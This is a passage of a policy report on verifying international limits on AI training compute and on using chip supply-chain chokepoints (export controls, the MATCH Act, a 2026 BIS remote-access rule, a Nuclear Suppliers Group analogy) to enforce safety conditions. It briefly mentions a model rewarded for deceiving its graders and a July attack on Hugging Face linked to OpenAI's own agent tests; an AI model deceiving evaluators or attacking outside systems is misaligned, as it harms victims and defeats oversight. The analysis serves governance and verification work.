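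The chips could also record their own work by signing a certificate that shows which program and data produced each result. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security features involved, counting both its own versions and AMD's. If chips had flaws that software could not repair, states might have to replace millions of them, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

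### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can help find large sites because cooling equipment is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW, and its large cooling plant looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. In one test, an automatic classifier of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

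Utility records are less useful alone, because data centres, aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines all draw large, steady amounts of power.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A state could also divide its chips among many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would need roughly 5 to 7.5 MW apiece, below the level that satellites can reliably detect. Together they could reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 145 days if training across them were as efficient as training at one site. It would not be quite as efficient, but a determined state might accept the delay.

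An undersea data centre would be well hidden once it was running, but Teague and colleagues consider this a less likely way to cheat. Perhaps only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables it would need, and others could in principle track them because commercial ships broadcast their positions. Maintenance would be even harder. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians often have to fix the connections by hand. Building underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory would be easier.

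#### Chips that already exist

Even a perfect register of new chips would leave out many of those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that researchers could trace 15.7 million of them to a specific owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those were as fast as H100s, a state that secretly held a tenth of them could reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in five months.

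Hidden chips seriously weaken any promise that no secret training will take place, but a register would still be useful. If every new chip were registered, the hidden stock would stop growing and would matter less as chips improved. States could take the largest plausible hidden stock into account when setting the limit. They would still be exposed at the start of an agreement, when they knew least about what the other side had kept back.

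#### People who know

Chips do not emit radiation or other signals that would make them easy to recognise from a distance, so states may depend on human sources even more than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A frontier training project also involves many people. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%, compared with 26% for a team of 30.

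A government hiding a project would keep the team small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. Team members' chances of exposing the project would also not be independent, since one frightening punishment could silence everybody. Three safety researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders. People who exposed a military project in an authoritarian state could lose far more. Baker and colleagues suggest giving staff regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report and financial rewards. They add that automation may make relying on whistleblowers less useful by reducing the number of people who know about a project.

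### Where the three main studies disagree

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers". Each layer is meant to cover all four of the inspectors' tasks, so that if one failed, others might still reveal a violation:

1. security features inside the chips;
2. network taps, which record data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure things such as power use, combined with repeats of declared work;
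4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues expect the last three layers to be available soonest, because these rely on people and have precedents. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues do not count satellite images as a layer, because a state could evade them too easily.

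Scher and Thiergart are more willing to rely on physical access where technology is missing. They think that registers, inspections and satellite searches could begin within a year if governments wanted them badly enough. New secure chips would take at least two years. A separate security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with an existing AI chip, would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. They made these estimates in November 2024, counting from the start of serious work. Cankaya and colleagues' device was still a design in June 2026, so most of the preparation for checking what a cluster computes remains to be done.

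Koopmanschap and Barten ask which part of the system would fail first as the limit gets lower, but they set no timetable. They divide the problem into controlling what known sites do, bringing new chips under control and finding hidden capacity, and conclude that the last would fail first. They are more confident than the others about known sites, because inspectors who could not tell what a cluster was doing could ask for its power to be cut. Cutting the power would stop a violation, but it would also shut down AI services that hospitals and businesses use. A state would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors make that decision.

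The studies also differ on how small a cluster inspectors need to monitor. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out small-scale computing, partly to reduce government intrusion. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres because a state could link them together. Each position is reasonable for a different limit. If the limit is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, inspectors can ignore a site with a few hundred chips unless it belongs to a large network. If it is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, they have to monitor such sites too, which makes the intrusion that concerns Baker and colleagues hard to avoid.

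None of the three shows that the United States and China could verify a limit on each other today. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each state carries out the measures properly at home, and do not examine how a rival would confirm this. With current tools, states could probably detect a large and careless violation, such as a new 150 MW data centre full of undeclared chips. A careful state that prepared for years would have a much better chance of avoiding detection.

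### Inspectors who could steal secrets

A state has good reason to fear that inspectors from a rival state will copy its model weights, learn its methods or plant a device that sabotages its chips. These inspectors might have orders to steal information, whereas an evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI might leak it to a competitor.

Baker and colleagues' main proposal is a small "trusted cluster" that both states protect. The inspecting state supplies and operates the chips, so it knows they have not been rigged to pass a test. The inspected state controls the building and everything that leaves it. The inspected state's models and data go into the cluster, and only a short answer comes out, perhaps just "complies" or "does not comply".

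A thief could hardly steal a model this way, because a thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, while a model with 500 billion weights fills about a terabyte. But even one answer could reveal a valuable secret, such as whether a rival uses a particular training method, so the two states would have to agree on the questions in advance. If the inspected state knew every question, it could prepare its models to pass. The states could reduce this problem by agreeing on the general type of test and keeping some details secret.

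Baker and colleagues suggest that equipment installed in the inspected state's data centres should have a simple design that both sides have examined, and that inspectors and hosts should take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for managing the inspectors themselves, whom the host's representatives accompany throughout their visits. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so a state might accept the risk of declaring its data centres. The nuclear precedent is less helpful for software, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but checking what a cluster computed requires giving at least a machine access to the code and weights that the state most wants to protect.

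### Why a compute check cannot show that a model is safe

A limit on training compute controls only one cause of danger. It would do little about further training that needs little compute, small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, or criminals with a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart chose large training runs as an example partly because they are easier to define than dangerous AI, and they expect the size of a run to become a poorer guide to risk.

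Two models trained with exactly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would both meet a limit of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, even if one learned from carefully checked tasks and the other was rewarded for deceiving its graders. A perfect audit of the number of operations would not distinguish them. A model above the limit might also be safer than either.

States could also use a trusted cluster to run safety tests on each other's models. The checks on declared work could confirm that the model under test was the one the state actually trained and used. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. But states would find the results as hard to interpret as METR and Apollo do. Inspectors would also have less freedom to investigate a surprising result, because every extra question could reveal a secret.

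## What each supply-chain state can require or withhold

If inspectors caught a state breaking a limit, other states would need a way to make it stop. They could refuse to sell it chips, or the machines and materials for making chips. The threat of refusal might also persuade a state to accept inspectors. How well either works depends on how many other suppliers there are and how soon the buyer could switch to one.

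### The main chokepoints

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns than deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of fast memory chips that sits beside an AI processor. The shares in the table are rounded industry estimates, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The last column is a rough judgement based on how long it takes to build a plant or approve a new supplier, and it could be wrong by years.

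| Stage | Main states and firms | Approximate share | What the government could require or block | How soon a buyer could find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States: Nvidia, AMD, Google | 90% of AI chips | Exports, and foreign-made chips that depend on US technology | 2 to 5 years for chips of similar quality |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands: ASML | All EUV machines and most DUV machines | Exports of machines, parts and technical help | 5 years or more for EUV |
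| Fabrication | Taiwan: TSMC | 90% of the most advanced processors | Exports of strategic goods, and TSMC's investments abroad | 3 to 5 years, though Samsung and Intel could take some orders sooner |
| Memory | South Korea: SK hynix, Samsung | 80% of high-bandwidth memory | Exports of strategic goods, and transfers of key technology | 2 to 3 years, mainly from Micron in the United States |
| Materials and equipment | Japan: Tokyo Electron, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | 90% of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips | Exports of equipment and chemicals | 1 to 3 years for many products, longer for some |
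| Minerals | China: several large refiners | 90% of refined rare earths and nearly all gallium | Exports of minerals and refining technology | Months from stockpiles, then several years to build refineries |
| Data centres | United States: Amazon, Microsoft, Google. Gulf states: G42, Humain. Southeast Asia: many operators, especially in Malaysia | United States well over half of AI computing power, the others much less | Permits, land and electricity, with inspection as a condition | Weeks if another country has spare capacity, otherwise 1 to 3 years |

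The strongest chokepoints are near the start of the chain, but restrictions there take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to a chipmaker, the chipmaker could keep using the ones it had, and developers might not notice a shortage of chips for years. A government that hosts a data centre could cut off its power the same day, but the developer could probably rent capacity in another country. A data-centre host is therefore better placed than the Netherlands to stop a particular training run, but less able to support a lasting limit.

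### Headquarters in one state, production in another

A government's options depend partly on whether a firm has its headquarters in the country or only its factory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. Switzerland has nine positions in the chain through companies headquartered there, but only one through production on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four through production on its territory, including chip assembly and testing.

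Liu and Turobov stress that neither link establishes government control by itself. The government of the country where a firm has its headquarters can give orders to the firm's directors, but managers at a plant abroad have to obey local law. The government of the country where the plant is located can close it, but may not have the designs, spare parts and engineers to keep it running. In 2025 the Dutch and Chinese governments each ran into these limits with Nexperia, a chipmaker with Dutch headquarters, a Chinese owner and a large packaging plant in China. The Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over the company's decisions, and China blocked exports from the plant. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

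Data centres can involve even more governments. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Malaysia can inspect the buildings, Singapore can investigate the company, and the United States can stop further chip deliveries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a 2023 US licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate.

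Some governments may overlook leverage they already have. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents for mentions of 137 elements. Four elements, including public subsidies and technical standards, accounted for about a third of all mentions, while a third of the elements never appeared.

### Limits on chipmaking machines

The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, recounts that one machine bound for China contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and Dutch officials saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and the machine was never shipped.

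In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the limits a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The same year, the Dutch extended their limits to the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

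The US government also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with US parts or technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended this authority to more foreign-made items and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Allies often prefer to write the restrictions themselves. After the Netherlands updated its rules earlier in 2024, the Dutch government replaced the US government as the licensing authority for two ASML machine models.

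#### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies a deadline to match US restrictions. Under the Senate version, US officials would have 150 days to secure comparable limits, with a conditional extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and more delay would materially harm US national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign manufacturers itself. The House version allows 240 days and does not let officials use its waiver to accept allied rules that have less practical effect.

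The proposed MATCH Act would cover most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

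They may not succeed. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people, that congressional leaders had approved adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, but the new version would make ASML and others ask for US permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the earlier version would have banned them from doing so.

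This change might increase US leverage. A chipmaker that needs a permit for repairs has a reason to follow the permit's terms, because US officials could withdraw it. If a ban had already cut the chipmaker off, officials would have less to threaten it with. A permit could in principle also carry conditions, such as letting inspectors see which chips the plant produces.

Both sides of the dispute over the bill have some evidence. By one estimate, Chinese plants have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since late 2023, to 340 or more. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses them to make AI processors, but industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each silicon wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. If a wafer costs the same to process, each working chip costs twice as much. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits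 further with their present tools, which suggests that the existing limits have had an effect.

But the export controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy local tools. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, though some of that growth might have happened anyway. ASML's chief financial officer argues that the bill would speed up the development of competing technology. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures partly support him. A wider ban would probably slow Chinese production for some years but leave the Netherlands and Japan with less leverage afterwards. That is a bad trade-off if they hope to use that leverage later to uphold a joint boundary that includes China.

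### The US rule of November 2026

Limits on machines do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. Companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still use them remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts this. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

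"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year and would take more than 50 years to reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A Chinese company could train a modest model with that many chips, but not one near the frontier.

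A company also could not easily combine several small rentals into one large training run. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies across linked data centres that share computing resources or workloads. It seems a company could still rent separately at unlinked sites and use those rentals to serve customers.

The rule also applies to chips already in data centres. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that US guidance in May had not required data centres to stop using such chips. Under the new rule, operators that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops do.

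Suppliers have to check the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about any forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers also have to watch for customers from permitted countries who are training models for Chinese companies. These checks cover ownership and use, but do not require anyone to assess whether a model is safe.

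#### Which countries need a licence

A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the final user's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. BIS thinks chips sent to these five countries are more likely than usual to end up with a forbidden buyer. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among approved companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several older groups of countries, one of which includes China. Norway and South Africa are not among the five, although press reports named them before the rule came out.

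Singapore is subject to the US rule on AI exports even though it belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on chips and minerals, whose declaration it signed in December 2025. *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the rule. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026) and is now trying to stop the MATCH Act. Membership evidently does not protect a state from US restrictions, which gives other states less reason to join a similar group for AI safety.

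BIS also warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring licences for more of their chips. Its legal authority to regulate data-centre services may be weaker. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law letting it control remote access. A foreign data-centre operator might cite that history to challenge the rule in court. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill that lawmakers plan to add to the defence package, has remote-access provisions that could settle whether BIS has this authority.

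### Using the same leverage to require safety

All these measures are meant to keep technology away from a rival. No supply-chain state is known to have withheld chips or machines from a developer in an allied country until the developer made its models safer. Nobody therefore knows whether an ally would comply, retaliate or look for another supplier.

A licence can carry conditions. In January 2026 BIS (2026) allowed some chip sales to China if the buyer demonstrated adequate security procedures and an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips to confirm how fast they were. A government could also use licence conditions to require an independent check of the developer, for example by licensing chips for a data centre only if every company training a frontier model there admitted an evaluator.

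The main difficulty is that many frontier developers are American and train their models in the United States. They do not need an export licence for chips they buy from Nvidia at home, so the US government would have to regulate them through a domestic law such as the FRONTIER Act. A foreign government would have to act further up the supply chain. Taiwan could attach a condition to the processors that TSMC makes for Nvidia. The Netherlands could attach one to ASML's machines, but that condition would have to pass from ASML through TSMC, Nvidia and the data centre to reach the developer.

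US rules already follow products through supply chains this long, so the idea has precedent. But foreign companies obey US rules largely because they need American technology and customers. If the Dutch stopped supplying TSMC over an American developer's safety record, they would also hurt ASML and people buying new phones. Dutch officials might also have to show that an unsafe model threatened national security, because governments designed most export laws to deal with weapons and similar dangers. The attack on Hugging Face makes that easier to argue than it was a year ago.

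States that host data centres could take the easier first step of requiring disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia could also ask who trains frontier models at each site and whether those models have had an independent assessment. A developer that did not want to answer might move to Thailand or the Gulf, unless governments there asked the same questions.

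### Where the leverage runs out

Brackett argues that the effect of export controls on China depends on enforcement, how fast Chinese alternatives improve and whether allies adopt similar limits. The US government's record on enforcement is mixed. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted buyers until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

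Its $4.8 billion in purchases would cover 160,000 H100s at $30,000 each, enough to perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three months. The real number of chips is probably lower, because newer chips cost more and the total may include other equipment. Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that tracks its chips.

Governments also have little control over chips a buyer already has. BIS warns that data centres that keep renting to Chinese companies without a licence may face future export restrictions. This is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a much weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it needs or plans to buy Chinese ones.

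A government can also change its mind about using its leverage. While some US officials were trying to keep chips from China, others had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped selling H200s, the most advanced chips in the scheme, to China. But a buyer has little reason to accept a lasting limit in return for chips if the supplier may reverse its policy after the next summit.

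#### Retaliation and dependence

China has chokepoints of its own. In September 2025 the United States began applying its export blacklist to firms that the listed companies owned. In October China retaliated by greatly tightening its limits on rare-earth exports, and both governments then suspended their measures under a truce. China has used its leverage to make the United States back down, which no American ally has done in the disputes over chipmaking machines.

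CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that China has threatened countermeasures if Washington goes ahead with the November rule. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that measures such as the MATCH Act were likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China. If President Trump signed the act by the end of December, the 150 days for talks with allies would end by late May, and the extension by late August. During those months, the Netherlands and Japan would have to choose between American restrictions on their companies and possible Chinese retaliation.

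Allies depend on the United States in other ways. South Korea and Japan host American troops, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and would hope for American help if China attacked. The Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix have factories in China, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* notes that they now need annual US licences to ship chipmaking tools there. Washington could refuse to renew those licences if Seoul tried to withhold memory from an American developer.

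This dependence makes it dangerous for an ally to impose a safety condition alone. The United States would find it much harder to punish Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together, because its developers could not get enough advanced chips without them.

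## How supply-chain states could set a joint boundary

The supply-chain states would have to agree on what they want from developers before they could act together. No group of states has yet adopted a joint boundary on AI development, though nuclear exporters have run a comparable scheme since the 1970s. The members of the US-led Pax Silica cooperate to protect the supply chain, not to limit what anyone builds with it.

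### What the states would have to decide

The states would first have to decide what to limit, and some candidates are hard to define. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. That definition suits a workshop report, but as a legal limit it would apply to an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug. A narrower rule might forbid AI agents from starting a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP unless a named person approves it. The states could base their definition on existing work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that many developers' safety policies already address autonomous AI improvement, and that British and American government bodies evaluate related abilities.

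States could set a threshold that combines an amount of compute with a measure of the model's ability. A training run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might trigger an independent test, and only the result would decide whether the developer had to stop. States could err on the low side when choosing the compute figure, because a developer caught by a figure that was too low would have to pay for a test but would not lose the model.

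The group also needs enough members that a buyer refused by one cannot buy elsewhere. For advanced AI chips, the essential members are the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, because most of these chips depend on American design, Taiwanese fabrication and Korean memory. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might be unable to sign, but it could write the same condition into its own export law. The Netherlands and Japan matter more over the long term, because without their machines and materials a new chipmaker would struggle to replace the members' supply. A limit on training would also need China to join.

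The states must then decide what counts as evidence and who has to supply it. Under a limit on training, a state that suspects a breach has to prove it, and the suspect run continues while governments argue. If supply depends on an audit, the buyer has to prove compliance and gets no chips until it does. The suppliers then rely less on having strong evidence of a breach, but one of them could obstruct a competitor's order by finding fault with the paperwork. The states could make this harder by agreeing in advance which auditors to accept, which records auditors must see and when an audit expires.

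A penalty deters more if it follows automatically, since no member can then protect its own company by blocking a vote. But automatic penalties also make audit errors more harmful. If auditors examined 20 compliant developers twice a year and wrongly failed them 5% of the time, there would be two wrongful suspensions a year. If a second team with the same error rate had to confirm each failure, and its errors were independent of the first team's, there would be one every ten years. The two teams would probably share some errors, and the second would sometimes clear a developer that deserved to fail. A second audit still seems worth a few weeks' delay, during which the suppliers could hold back new chips.

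Finally, a limit that needs every member's consent to change will soon be out of date. A technical panel could propose a new threshold every six months, and it would take effect unless, say, two-thirds of the members objected. Governments dislike giving up a veto, but they might accept this procedure for numbers and definitions if new obligations still required unanimity.

### Four kinds of boundary

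The table ranks four possible boundaries from weakest to strongest. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Boundary | Strength | Main cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| States notify one another of serious incidents | Low; it prevents nothing directly but lets others defend themselves | Embarrassment and lawsuits for developers that report | Easy to check a report, hard to know what is missing |
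| States accept one another's independent audits | Moderate, if each state requires an audit | Audit fees, and dependence on the most lenient member | Fairly easy; another state can repeat an audit |
| Chips ship only to developers with a current audit | High for developers that need new chips | Lost sales, and a reason to find other suppliers | Easy to check the certificate, harder to check who uses the chips |
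| States limit training or automated AI research | Highest | Delayed benefits from better models | Hard, especially for research |

Notification would be the quickest to start, and US lawmakers have already drafted rules that a group of states could copy. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, describes two bills. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and disclose whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would also cover models used only inside a company, such as one that shows without prompting that it can materially speed up AI research.

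If the 72-hour clock starts only when a developer recognises that its own agents were involved, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. States could reduce this problem by also accepting reports from victims and passing them on at once.

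Under mutual recognition, a developer would need one audit instead of five, but it could choose the most lenient country to do it. Aviation authorities have met this difficulty, since they usually rely heavily on the aircraft certificates of the manufacturer's home country. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, it emerged that the US authority had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. European regulators then insisted on their own review before the aircraft flew again in Europe. States that recognise each other's AI audits should keep the right to conduct their own reviews, and preferably use it before an accident happens.

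### An order for 100,000 chips

Suppose a data-centre company in the Gulf orders 100,000 AI chips from Nvidia, and an American developer plans to train its next model on them. Suppose also that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea have agreed to let an order of this size ship only if the developer has a current audit.

The data-centre company names the developer in its licence application. The developer supplies a company-wide certificate, less than six months old, from an auditor on the three states' common list. The US licensing office confirms with the auditor that the certificate is genuine and that no later incident has invalidated it. Taiwan and South Korea also receive the application and have 30 days to object. Officials leave the safety assessment to the auditor and check only whether the audit is valid, since few of them could assess a frontier model.

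Any of the three governments can block an order. The United States can deny the export licence, Taiwan can stop TSMC from supplying the processors, and South Korea can withhold the memory. But Taiwan or South Korea would hesitate to block an order that Washington had approved, because both rely on American military support. They might find it easier to object if an objection led to a second audit rather than a refusal.

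Suppliers keep more influence if they deliver the chips in batches. Assume the chips are H100s and the developer uses all of them on one training run. If they arrive together, the run reaches 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about 145 days, and the suppliers have none of the order left to withhold. If they arrive in four batches of 25,000, 90 days apart, the run takes about 280 days, and the suppliers can ask for a current audit again before each of the three later batches.

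But if the audit expires and the suppliers refuse the third batch, the developer can continue with 50,000 chips and reach the same total after about 334 days, less than two months later than planned. Withholding the rest of an order is therefore a weak sanction against a run that has already started. The suppliers would have more influence if repairs and software updates also depended on a current audit.

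#### How a buyer might avoid the rule

Ten subsidiaries could each order 10,000 chips, so the licensing office would have to add up orders by ultimate parent and final user. The data-centre company could claim that the chips were for ordinary cloud customers and later rent the chips to the developer. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access addresses a similar trick by requiring suppliers to find out who uses the computing power, and an audit condition would need the same check. The developer might also set up a new company with a clean record and almost nothing to audit, so the auditor would have to treat companies that share staff, models or owners as one developer.

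The rule would have less effect on a developer that doesn't need the shipment. Such a developer could train in the United States on chips bought there, unless American law imposed the same condition. It could also use chips stockpiled before the rule began, or switch to Chinese ones. The rule would therefore mainly affect companies that want to expand quickly with the newest chips. For the next few years, that probably includes nearly every frontier developer outside China.

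Conditional supply also creates a political problem. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a fear among US partners that Washington could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. An audit condition would increase this fear if US officials alone decided which audits were good enough. European companies are already trying to depend less on others, and ASML and the French developer Mistral are jointly developing computing capacity in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). A common list of auditors that no member could change alone would give allies some protection.

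### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada began meeting in London to agree on stricter export rules. The group had 15 members by 1978, when it published its guidelines, and now has 48.

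The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel and specialised equipment. Before a member exports anything on the list, the buyer's government must promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive, to protect it from theft and to let IAEA inspectors verify its use. The buyer must also impose the same conditions on anyone it passes the item to. Each member carries out the guidelines through its own export law, not under a treaty. Members share information about refusals, which makes it harder for a buyer to try one supplier after another. AI supply-chain states could copy most of this without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

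At first the group required inspections only of what its members had supplied, so a buyer could run an imported reactor under inspection and a weapons programme alongside it. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the group began to require states without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspections, known as safeguards, of all their nuclear material. An AI rule would have the same gap if the audit covered only the data centre that received the chips, because the developer could train its most dangerous model elsewhere, so the rule should require an audit of the whole company.

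India could not meet the 1992 condition because it would not open its military facilities. The United States wanted nuclear trade and closer relations with India, and in September 2008 it persuaded the group to grant an exception. The group works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but they eventually gave way. India had agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and it restated its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

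The exception for India gave inspectors access to more of its reactors, but it weakened the rule. Pakistan wanted similar treatment, and China supplied it with more reactors, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. Any buyer could conclude that a country that is important enough can wait for the conditions to change instead of meeting them.

An AI suppliers' group would face this pressure sooner, because many of the developers seeking exceptions would be based in its most powerful member state. The group could at least make every exception expire after a year and publish the reasons for granting it. It would also lack an inspectorate to rely on. The nuclear suppliers could use the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, but there are few AI auditors, and no government has yet licensed one to approve exports.

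### What Pax Silica's members have agreed

The United States briefly had its own, much broader licensing system for AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted chip exports to most countries and given data centres that met security standards easier access. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the US government rescinded the rule that May, and that Pax Silica, which promises trusted partners access to American technology, had no licensing requirements.

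According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven states signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan attended the launch only as a guest. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

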